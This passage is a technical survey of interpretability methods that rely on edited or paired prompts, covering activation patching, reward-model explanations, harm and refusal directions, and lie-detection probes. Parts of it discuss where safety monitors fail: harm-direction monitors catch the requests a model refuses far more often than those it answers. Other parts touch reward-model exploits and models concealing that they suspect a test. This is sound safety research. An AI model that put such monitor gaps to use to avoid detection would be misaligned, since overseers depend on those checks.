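That result concerns tools for reading a model's activations. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim about an edit, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools up to five times. Activation oracles answer questions about activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in words, and sparse autoencoders split them into labeled features.

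None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone. With Gemma as the target, every setting the researchers tried changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Using other companies' models as the predictor did not change the conclusion.

The tools changed some predictions, for better and for worse. Their outputs usually included both the thing being edited and the resulting behavior, but almost never contained a statement that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit had an effect. A causal claim needs an alternative for comparison, which a description of what is active in a single run may lack.

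These tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked an auditor to find it. Such a quirk often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural behavior is usually already in the prompt. The new result doesn't rule out that better tools, or methods that intervene on activations, could help. The test is also somewhat artificial, as Karvonen and colleagues admit, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. They used questions with known answers to judge whether the tools can be trusted on questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

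A model can also learn to predict how edits will change its own behavior. After training on CHIVE's results, two Qwen models became much better at this and came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8 given the same material. They didn't appear to be relying on private knowledge of themselves, since a different model trained on the same data predicted a model's behavior as well as the model itself did.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers trained models to say how their answer would change without a cue in the prompt, such as a system prompt that describes the user as a fiction writer or a kindergarten teacher. For refusals, the models could answer only that they would refuse or comply. The training slightly changed the models' behavior, so some of the training labels became out of date. When the old label and the new behavior disagreed,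 the models' explanations matched the new behavior 63% of the time for refusals and about 80% of the time on two tests of deference to users. This happened only when the researchers also trained the model to stay close to its original behavior. The result shows that explanations can track changes in behavior, which is a weaker claim than that models have privileged access to the causes.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reuses CHIVE to produce training data, with 4,520 questions about Qwen3.6-27B. To save money, it collects 10 responses per prompt rather than 30, so a measured rate can only change in steps of 10 percentage points. The paper also uses 10 points as its cutoff for an edit with little effect, which corresponds to a change in just one response.

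### Supplying the fact a model said was missing

A model's explanation sometimes suggests what to edit. For example, its explanation for rejecting a candidate answer may be that the text about the candidate left something out. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such explanations by adding the missing fact and asking again.

In one case, a Llama model was given short profiles of six films and asked which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its explanation for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a year of death to that profile, in a sentence adapted from another film's. The model then switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. The sentence was false, but that doesn't matter here because the model's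 original explanation was only that the information was missing.

Adding any sentence to a profile might draw attention to it, so as a control, Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile. He also added each of the two sentences to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. The main tests used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and each test had four or six candidates to choose from.

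In the table, the first number is the count of cases where the model switched to the edited candidate only under the first condition. The second is the count where it switched only under the second condition. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correcting for twelve comparisons.

| Conditions compared | Four candidates | Six candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate | 25 to 7* | 32 to 15 |
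| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 | 22 to 5* |
| Missing fact, at the rejected or the unmentioned candidate | 34 to 18 | 51 to 25* |
| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected or the unmentioned candidate | 19 to 9 | 36 to 9* |

The first row is the best evidence that the stated reason matters. With four candidates, the result remains significant when any one of the three models is left out, though it involves only 32 of about 380 cases. The effect at the unmentioned candidate is less certain, because it is significant only with six candidates and is no longer reliable without Mistral. In a further test on three other models, neither effect of the missing fact was significant after correction.

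The most reliable difference, in the last row, is that the same irrelevant sentence affected the choice more when it appeared in the rejected candidate's profile. The rejected candidate is usually the model's second choice, so a small change may be enough to put it first. An overseer who had added the missing fact without a control could easily have mistaken some of this effect for evidence that the model had explained itself honestly.

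The control sentence has its own confound. In the film example, it was a claim that *The Hole in the Wall* was a season of a Chilean football league. A model might ignore this claim because it is nonsense, not just because it is irrelevant. When Rastogi looked only at the third of cases where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the four-candidate effect at the rejected candidate weakened and was no longer significant.

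The program that read the models' answers also affected the conclusions. In 17% of the responses that could be checked, an early version recorded a model's choice as the candidate the model had just rejected. If this error had not been corrected, six of the twelve comparisons would have looked significant instead of four. Rastogi says it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

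### Editing responses to explain a reward model

An overseer who wants to explain a reward model's score can edit the response and see how the score changes. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) does this for pairs of responses, using a fixed list of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, a language model identifies the relevant words in both responses, then edits them to make the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better.

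Jiang and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to pass a chemistry exam. One response recommends revising bonding types and practicing with a friend, and it beats another that says the exam sounds tricky and suggests maybe reading a book. If the better response is edited to recommend revising "some things," it still wins. If it is edited to tell the student to copy from a friend, it loses. They call the first edit a semifactual, because the preference survives, and the second a counterfactual, because the preference reverses.

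Whether an edit reverses the reward model's preference depends on the rejected response as well as the edit. The vague advice was still preferred, but the response it was compared with offered almost no help. Against a rejected response nearly as good as the original, the same loss of detail might have reversed the preference. These results therefore don't show that cheating affects the reward model's scores more than vagueness does. Jiang and colleagues partly address this problem by counting reversals over many pairs, though the counts still depend on which pairs they use.

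The fixed list of attributes is also a limitation. If a reward model is biased toward answers that repeat the question, none of the 15 attributes describes that bias.

### Rewriting twice

Editing a response can also change more than intended. A language model asked to make a review more negative and change nothing else may also correct its spelling. If a reward model penalizes spelling mistakes, the difference between its scores for the two versions will then reflect the corrected spelling as well as the change in tone.

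*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting the response a second time to restore the original attribute. It then compares the scores of the two rewrites and leaves out the score of the original. If the editor fixes spelling every time, both rewrites have perfect spelling, so the difference between their scores no longer includes the effect of those fixes.

For a response *y* that has the attribute, the estimated effect on the reward *R* is

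*R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0))

where Re(*y*, 0) is a rewrite that removes the attribute, and Re(…, 1) puts it back. For a response that starts without the attribute, the two rewrites happen in the opposite order. The researchers average these differences over many responses.

The researchers tested the method on an attribute that should make no difference, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that started with one. One review, full of scrambled words, began with "It" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite began with "It" again, kept the correct spelling and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.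 Over the whole test, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more mistakes, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong.

The proof that the method works relies on two assumptions. First, the unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. If the editor fixed spelling only when making a review more positive, for example, the two rewrites would still differ in spelling. Second, the unwanted changes must affect the score by the same amount whether or not the response has the attribute. Neither assumption will hold exactly in practice, but Reber and colleagues present them as sufficient conditions, and the method did well in their tests.

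The direction of the edit can matter even when the editing is perfect. Making helpful responses unhelpful can affect the score quite differently from making unhelpful responses helpful. Averaging the two effects can hide this difference, so an overseer has to decide which one they want to know about.

When Reber and colleagues applied the double rewrite to leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than under the usual method of comparing the average scores of long and short responses. They suggest that the well-known bias toward long responses may be mainly an artifact of that comparison, in which longer responses also tend to differ in other ways.

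In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the double rewrite to study five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. In their controlled pairs, models preferred the longer response 60.1% of the time and the more structured one 89.5% of the time. They also asked people to judge 100 pairs for each feature. Reward models' strong preference for structure matched human judgments best, with a disagreement rate of about 15%, compared with over 50% for vagueness and jargon.

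An edit can show that a feature raises the score, but someone still has to decide whether the feature should raise it. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced this to 32.5% by training the models further on pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was marked as rejected.

### Adding and removing a feature

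*RewardExplainer* replaces the fixed list of attributes with a language model, the explainer, trained to read two responses and propose in free text why the reward model scored one higher. The explainer might write that the higher-scoring response "states the answer before the details."

Each proposal then has to pass two tests. Another model adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. The researchers use the results to train the explainer further, rewarding proposals that passed both tests over proposals that didn't. (The method is a form of preference training, here applied to explanations.)

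Before this further training, 32% of the proposals that an explainer built on Qwen3-4B made about the reward model FsfairX passed both tests. Afterwards 48% did, still less than half. The figure was 36% for GPT-4o, which had supplied the examples for the explainer's initial training, and 21% for the fixed-attribute method of Jiang and colleagues. The same explainer improved nearly as much on the reward model Skywork (from 27% to 41%), but much less on RM-Mistral-7B (from 38% to 43%).

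In one example, a reward model scored two wrong solutions to the equation 2*v* − 24 + 26 = 0, whose answer is *v* = −1. The higher-scoring response works through the steps and arrives at *v* = 24, while the lower-scoring one just states that *v* = 4. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the short response raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. At least in this example, the reward model seems to give higher scores to responses that appear to work through the problem.

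Unlike the double rewrite, this procedure compares edited responses with unedited ones. Requiring both tests gives some protection against side effects of editing, because an editor who polishes everything will raise scores whether adding or removing the feature, which makes the removal test harder to pass. It gives less protection against side effects that reverse along with the feature. If adding an explanation lengthens a response and removing it shortens the response, a reward model that rewards only length will pass both tests.

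Another example, a question about why cattle can fly, shows how an edit can change more than the intended feature. The proposed feature is answering directly before giving context. To add it, the editor put a plain statement that cattle cannot fly in front of a muddled answer, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the original answer had also implied that cattle have wings, so the new sentence may have earned points for accuracy. The removal was cleaner, since the editor just moved the statement in the better response from before the explanation to after it, and the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8. Two language models graded a sample of such edits and gave them an average of more than 9 out of 10, so most edits may be about as clean as the removal, or the graders may be lenient.

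The researchers also used the explainer to find features that raise a reward model's score without improving the answer. From 50 pairs of responses they identified six, including padding, polished wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. To make the reward model less susceptible to these features, they took human preference data, kept each chosen response, and rewrote the rejected one to include one of the six. They checked that the chosen response was still better, then trained the reward model to prefer it. Because the feature now appears in the rejected response, the reward model can no longer rely on it to identify the better response.

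The table shows how three reward models scored on a test of resistance to such tricks. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

| Reward model | Before | With ordinary data | With edited rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

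The comparison with ordinary data is useful because ordinary data accounts for more than half of the improvement in all three models. Only the rest, between 0.4 and 3.1 points, can be credited to the edits. On a separate test of general judgment, FsfairX improved slightly while the other two got slightly worse.

Since only the rejected responses had been edited, a reward model could have learned to penalize the editor's style rather than the six features. Results on a second benchmark make this somewhat less likely. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that a language model edited both responses in each pair in the part of this benchmark that tests for superficial quality, so penalizing edited text would not favor either one. Reward models trained on the edited data also scored higher on the benchmark as a whole than those trained on ordinary data, by about 5 points for FsfairX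 and 4 for RM-Mistral-7B, but by only 0.3 for Skywork.

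## Paired prompts in the study of model internals

Editing a prompt can show that a word changes the response, as CHIVE's experiments did with parameter names, but it doesn't show where inside the model the change takes effect. To find out, researchers compare the activations that two prompts produce. Their findings depend on the choice of second prompt, because the comparison can't reveal the effect of anything the two prompts share.

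### Copying an activation from one run to another

Activation patching uses two prompts and three runs of the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in," which a model should complete with "Paris." The changed prompt, "The Colosseum is in," should lead to "Rome."

In the first run, the researchers give the model the clean prompt and save its activations. In the second, they give it the changed prompt and record the output. In the third, they give it the changed prompt again but overwrite the activation at one place in the model, such as one layer at the position of one word, with the one saved from the first run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual. If it now answers "Paris," the copied activation carries something that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum.

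The output often lands somewhere between the two original answers, so researchers measure how far it moves:

*effect* = (*D*(patched) − *D*(changed)) / (*D*(clean) − *D*(changed))

Here *D* is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome." An effect of 0 means copying the activation did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. Suppose *D* is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the changed prompt and 2 in the patched run. Patching then recovers 6 of the 8 points between the two prompts, an effect of 0.75. "Rome" is the foil for "Paris" in this measure, much as "crying" was for "barking" in Yin and Neubig's method.

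One patch tests only one place in the model. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, notes that researchers normally repeat the procedure across layers, word positions and prompt pairs.

### What the changed prompt determines

A positive result is evidence only about what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* by pairing a prompt about the Colosseum with several comparison prompts.

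| Prompts compared | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" | where the model handles the landmark and recalls facts about it |
| "The Colosseum is in" and "Il Colosseo è dentro" | where it stores the language of the prompt |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "… the country of" | where it settles which fact to recall |

Patching with only the first pair misses any part of the model that recognizes English or registers that the answer should be a place, because such parts do the same thing on both prompts. A researcher who used only that pair might therefore mistakenly report having found all the parts responsible for answering the question. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about a prompt that asks which country Angela Merkel leads. If the changed prompt asks about Joe Biden, patching won't find parts that respond equally to any political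 leader.

The choice of changed prompt can also determine whether patching detects a component that matters. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize." One component carries information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace," where a neuron produces "Prize" only if it receives both words. If the changed prompt replaces both words at random, copying in the first component's clean activation doesn't restore "Prize," because "Peace" is still missing. If the changed prompt replaces only "Nobel," the same copy should restore it. *PatchLens* treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere, but that conclusion would be wrong in this circuit.

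Copying in the opposite direction also gives a different answer, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not symmetric. Researchers can put activations from the changed prompt into the clean run and see what breaks. In the Nobel circuit, this identifies the first component even when both words have changed, since losing either one is enough to stop the model from predicting "Prize." Copying clean activations into the changed run tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behavior, while copying the other way tests whether the clean activations being replaced are necessary to maintain it.

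Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of changed prompt matters in GPT-2 XL. Earlier researchers studying factual recall had kept the words of the prompt, added random noise to the model's representation of the landmark, and concluded that recall happens mainly in early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with word replacement on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five adjacent layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak near layer 16. When they replaced the landmark with another one, the peak no longer stood out. The effect's highest value was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement.

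They recommend replacing words rather than adding noise, because they suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text would not produce. But they don't claim that the peak under noise was an illusion, and noise doesn't always give the sharper result. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, word replacement produced the stronger concentration. Noise may also damage nearly everything the model represents about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a landmark at all, whereas swapping in the Colosseum changes only which landmark it is. If so, the two methods measure different things.

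Methods are hard to compare when their results depend on how the input was changed. In *MIB* (2025), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues present a benchmark for techniques that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task. They argue that the changed input largely defines the task, so they give every original input a fixed set of changed versions. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary." If the changed version contains a randomly chosen name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, rather than simply producing the right name. A community competition built on the benchmark kept the fixed pairings (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Fixed pairings make scores comparable, but they don't ensure that the pairs are right for a particular question.

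A second kind of changed prompt can help show what a probe detects in multiple-choice questions. The first option is normally labeled A and the second B, so a probe that predicts the model's answer could be detecting either the winning option's position or its letter, and its accuracy on ordinary prompts supports both explanations equally. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) shuffled the letters while keeping the options in order. Just after the last option, their probe could still predict the winning position but not the letter. Close to the point where the model answers, it could predict the letter but not the position. The models therefore seem to choose an option first and attach the letter later. For patching, Wong and colleagues also used two kinds of changed prompt, one that swaps the correct letter and one that swaps the correct content.

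### Subtracting one group from another

An answer option's position and letter coincide because of a labeling convention. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so harm and refusal also coincide, which makes them hard to tell apart inside a model.

The usual tool is a difference of means. Researchers collect activations from two groups of prompts, average each group, and subtract:

*v* = mean(group 1) − mean(group 2)

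The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can score how far a new activation lies along that direction by multiplying it by *v*, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products. They can also add *v* to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, to see how the response changes.

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the groups, intended or not. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) took harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless ones from another. All the harmful prompts ended in a full stop and almost none of the harmless ones did, so a classifier using only the final punctuation separated them with an AUC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before computing any directions.

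Tidying the text in this way can't separate harm from refusal. Suppose an activation had only two coordinates, one for whether the request is harmful and one for whether the model will refuse it. Requests would then fall into four groups.

| Group | Example | (harm, refusal) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful | declines to help someone embezzle money | (1, 1) |
| Accepted harmless | explains how to wash colored laundry | (0, 0) |
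| Refused harmless | declines to say which cleaners are dangerous to mix | (0, 1) |
| Accepted harmful | helps someone embezzle money | (1, 0) |

A researcher who compares the first two groups, which are the easiest to collect, gets

(1, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1)

This direction combines harm and refusal in equal parts. Adding the harm term to the refusal term, the harmless question about cleaners that the model refused scores 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1, and the embezzlement request that it helped with scores 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. A monitor that used this direction would give a needless refusal the same score as help with a crime. Collecting more prompts of the two kinds used to find the direction wouldn't change that.

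Holding refusal fixed gives a direction for harm alone, and holding harm fixed gives one for refusal alone:

(1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0)

(1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1)

With the first of these, the cleaners question scores 0 and the embezzlement request scores 1. The researcher could also have found the harm direction by comparing two accepted groups, since (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 0). In a real model, the two comparisons may give different directions, because the activation for a refused harmful request may not be a simple sum of a harm part and a refusal part. Real activations also have thousands of unlabeled coordinates.

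Researchers have often had good reasons to use only harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmless prompts that it answers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), for example, filtered out harmful prompts that the model didn't refuse and harmless prompts that it refused. This gives clean examples of refusing and complying, but it removes the cases that could show whether a direction represents refusal, harm or both.

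### Harmfulness and refusal in real models

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) restored those cases in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They collected all four groups of instructions and recorded activations at both the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the fixed tokens that a chat format adds after the instruction.

At each position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the refused harmful instructions and the accepted harmless ones separately, then checked which average the mismatched groups were closer to.

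| Position | Accepted harmful instructions were closer to | Refused harmless instructions were closer to |
|---|---|---|
| End of the instruction | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| End of the whole prompt | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

At the end of the instruction, the activations clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, and at the end of the prompt, by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues then computed a harm direction at the first position by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, and took a refusal direction from the second position.

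In the toy case, the researcher separates harm from refusal by choosing which groups to subtract, but here most of the separation comes from choosing where to read the activations. If the end of the instruction contains no refusal signal, the refused harmful group is at (1, 0) instead of (1, 1) at that position, and even the ordinary subtraction gives a pure harm direction. The mismatched groups are the evidence that this condition roughly holds.

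In an online post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues discuss the objection that activations at the end of the prompt may also encode harmfulness, and that the model may have misclassified the mismatched cases. It would then accept some harmful instructions because it had classified them as harmless. The activations would group the same way under either explanation, so grouping alone can't show which is correct.

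Steering the model toward a refusal doesn't distinguish the two directions either, because adding either one makes the model refuse harmless instructions. To create a situation in which the directions should have different effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question after the instruction, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

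In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a user wants to make a cake, and the model normally answers "No." It answers "Certainly" when they add the harm direction, but still answers "No" when they add the refusal direction. The harm direction therefore leads to a refusal in one setting and to an agreeing word in the other. This is easier to explain if the direction changes the model's assessment of how harmful the request is than if it merely makes refusals more likely.

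The evidence about the refusal direction is harder to interpret. "No" is the correct answer in the cake example, but it also appears in refusals, so a direction that promotes such words would leave it unchanged. In the bomb example, the model normally answers "Certainly," and adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No." This suggests that the direction promotes the words of a refusal even when they give the wrong answer. But "No" still answers the question, which a refusal would not do, so what researchers call the refusal direction may be narrower than the name implies.

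Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. An overseer who computed a harm direction from requests about weapons, for example, would have to check that it also worked for requests about fraud.

### How far the two directions overlap

Researchers usually measure the overlap between two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only around 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions in Llama 2. Reblitz-Richardson found a similarly low cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, a more recent model that reasons before it answers (*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, 2026).

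Both figures are less informative than they look, because they compare harm at one position with refusal at a later one. Reblitz-Richardson also measured the overlap elsewhere in GPT-OSS.

| Where the harm and refusal directions come from | Cosine in GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|
| Harm at the end of the instruction, refusal later | 0.16 |
| Both at the end of the instruction | 0.977 |
| Refusal within the model's reasoning, compared with harm | 0.49 |

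(The second and third figures are from activations rescaled so that a few very large coordinates don't dominate. Without the rescaling, the third would be 0.57.)

At the end of the instruction, the refusal and harm directions are almost identical. Reblitz-Richardson explains that they come from overlapping contrasts, so finding harm in the refusal direction there is "close to tautological." This is the (1, 1) problem in a real model. If the refused requests are mostly the harmful ones, subtracting accepted from refused is nearly the same calculation as subtracting harmless from harmful.

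The low figure has the opposite weakness, since changing the position where activations are read can change a direction greatly even when the contrast stays the same. Llorente-Saguer computed harm directions from the same prompts at the same layer in four small models, reading the activations in two ways. One took the largest value of each coordinate over the words of the prompt, and the other used only the last position. The resulting directions were about 73° apart (a cosine of roughly 0.3). Each still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the other's activations, with AUCs from 0.91 to 0.99. A cosine of 0.16 corresponds to about 81°, so much of the apparent separation between harm and refusal could come from the change of position.

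Someone who agrees with Zhao and colleagues could reply that the positions differ because one carries harm and the other refusal. Llorente-Saguer acknowledges that the measurements don't distinguish between these explanations. The harm question is better evidence because it tests what the directions do. Reblitz-Richardson repeated that test and found that adding the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter test on Llama, which used a random direction of the same size for comparison, the harm direction flipped no replies, so the causal evidence in this replication comes from Qwen.

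Reblitz-Richardson also used patching to test what a refusal depends on, and the results differed between models. The experiments used pairs of matched requests, one harmful and one harmless. Each patch copied between the two requests only the part of an activation that lay along certain directions. The experiments then measured how much of the effect of copying the whole activation remained. Some patches used only the harm direction, while others used up to 16 directions computed from the contrast between morally loaded and neutral texts. The measured effect was a change in the model's internal signal for refusal or for moral judgment.

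In OLMo-3-7B, the harm direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the full effect on refusal. Sixteen moral directions reproduced only 0.24 of it, although they reproduced 0.66 of the effect on moral judgment. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on harm and little on other moral content. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.59 for harm alone, so refusal there seems to depend on moral content more broadly. At the same layer in OLMo, the moral directions reproduced 0.43. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to classify it. Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the patching test on GPT-OSS, so the only evidence that its refusals depend on harm is the overlap between directions.

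The contrast between OLMo and Llama is interesting but uncertain. The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs, and the only confidence interval for the gap between judgment and refusal includes zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of requests at the most harmful level of one test, so there was little refusal behavior to explain. About three quarters of the effect on its refusal signal lay outside the moral directions.

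The matched requests also have confounds. In one illustrative pair, the harmful request asks how to make a toxin at home, and the harmless one asks how to store household cleaning chemicals safely. Like the questions about cleaners and laundry, the two are similarly worded but differ in subject as well as in harm. A pair that kept the substance the same and changed only what the person wanted to do with it would be harder to write but easier to interpret.

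### Model errors as evidence

The toy case needs at least one of the mismatched groups, which in practice consist of the model's mistakes, and a well-trained model makes few mistakes. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, drew eight responses from Gemma-4-31B to each of 647 harmful requests, and the model complied at least once with only 60 of them. Those 60 are probably atypical. They may be milder or vaguer than the rest, or concern subjects that the training covered poorly. If so, subtracting them from the refused requests would give a result that reflects these differences as well as refusal.

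Karne's measurements suggest that this difficulty is real. At the end of the instruction, the harmful requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 to 4.9 standard deviations above ordinary requests on the harm direction, while those it answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5 above. On this scale, the answered harmful requests were closer to ordinary requests than to the refused ones, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found accepted harmful instructions closer to the refused harmful group. The studies used different models and measured closeness differently, so their results don't flatly contradict each other. But in Gemma, the harm and refusal readings clearly move together.

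There are two possible explanations for this. Gemma may have answered these requests because it represented them as less harmful. Zhao and colleagues raised this objection about the end of the prompt, and here it applies to the end of the instruction. Alternatively, the direction itself may partly encode refusal. Karne built one version of the harm reading from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, without holding refusal fixed. The model would presumably have refused most of the harmful prompts, so the comparison may have produced a direction closer to (1, 1) than to (1, 0).

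Under either explanation, a monitor would be less likely to catch the harmful requests that the model answers than those it refuses. Zhao and colleagues proposed using the harm reading as a safeguard, called Latent Guard, partly to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Karne set a version of it to flag 1% of ordinary requests. In every set of harmful requests, it caught those that Gemma refused at least 2.8 times as often as those that Gemma answered.

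The other mismatched group, harmless requests that were refused, is unusual in a different way because many of them contain alarming words, as the question about dangerous cleaners does. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) first found a cosine of about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions. A further test varied harm and alarming wording separately, and showed that refusals of harmless but alarming prompts had made the two directions look more distinct than they were.

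Researchers can avoid relying on mistakes by writing the missing cases themselves, although it is hard to change one property without changing the other. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an attempt to vary both how harmful a secret instruction was and how well it fitted the role the model was playing. Independent judges gave the harmful instructions that fitted the role an average harm rating of 22.7, compared with 72.1 for those that didn't fit.

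The positions also differ in the tokens they contain. Every prompt ends in the same formatting token, so a difference between groups at that position can't come from the token itself. The last token of the instruction changes from one request to the next, and in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), it explained the harm readings in 71 of 75 training runs. An overseer who wants to use the end of the instruction could give the harmful and harmless requests the same last word and check whether the harm direction still separates them.

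## Honest and deceptive pairs in lie detection

Developers who train a probe to detect lies need honest statements for comparison, and these nearly always differ from the lies in some way besides honesty. Harm and refusal are hard to separate for the same reason. Developers also need a second set of innocent examples to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm.

### Contrast-consistent search

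In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what a model represents as true without using labeled examples, since people make labeling mistakes and can't label the answers to some questions at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies instead on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

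The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and make two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No." One text is true and the other false, but the method doesn't know which. They record the model's activations for both. Because the texts also end in different words, they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and treat the "No" texts the same way. Then they look for a probe *p* that turns an activation into a probability of being true. For each question, the loss to be made small is

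*L* = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

where *x*⁺ is the "Yes" text and *x*⁻ the "No" text. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would manage that while distinguishing nothing, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to 0.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No." The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. A probe that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true," so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy in their tests.

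On ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with the correct labels. When the researchers tried to mislead a model called UnifiedQA by first showing it a series of wrong answers, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

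The loss matters much less than the pairs. Burns and colleagues also applied two standard statistical methods to the differences between paired activations, reaching 69.2% and 69.8% accuracy. The first method finds the direction along which the differences vary most. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, credit Emmons with pointing out that these results reach 97% or 98% of the new method's accuracy. If so, whoever writes the pairs largely determines what the probe finds.

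### What else differs within a pair

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would satisfy their loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text whenever the question mentions an animal, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The proof shows only that such a probe exists. Training might never find it, and a simple probe might be unable to express it.

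Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that training sometimes finds the wrong feature. In one, they paired two copies of each film review, one labeled "positive" and the other "negative", and the usual methods recovered the review's sentiment well. They then added a sentence to both texts giving a randomly chosen opinion from someone called Alice. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One label in every pair agrees with Alice and the other disagrees, so agreement with Alice differs between the two texts as consistently as truth does. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may have detected only whether the same word appeared twice, rather than an opinion.

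Real data rarely contains anything like Alice. But the probes' accuracy also varied noticeably when the researchers tried three natural prompt wordings for a set of questions about common misconceptions, and the method provides no way to tell which wording is right.

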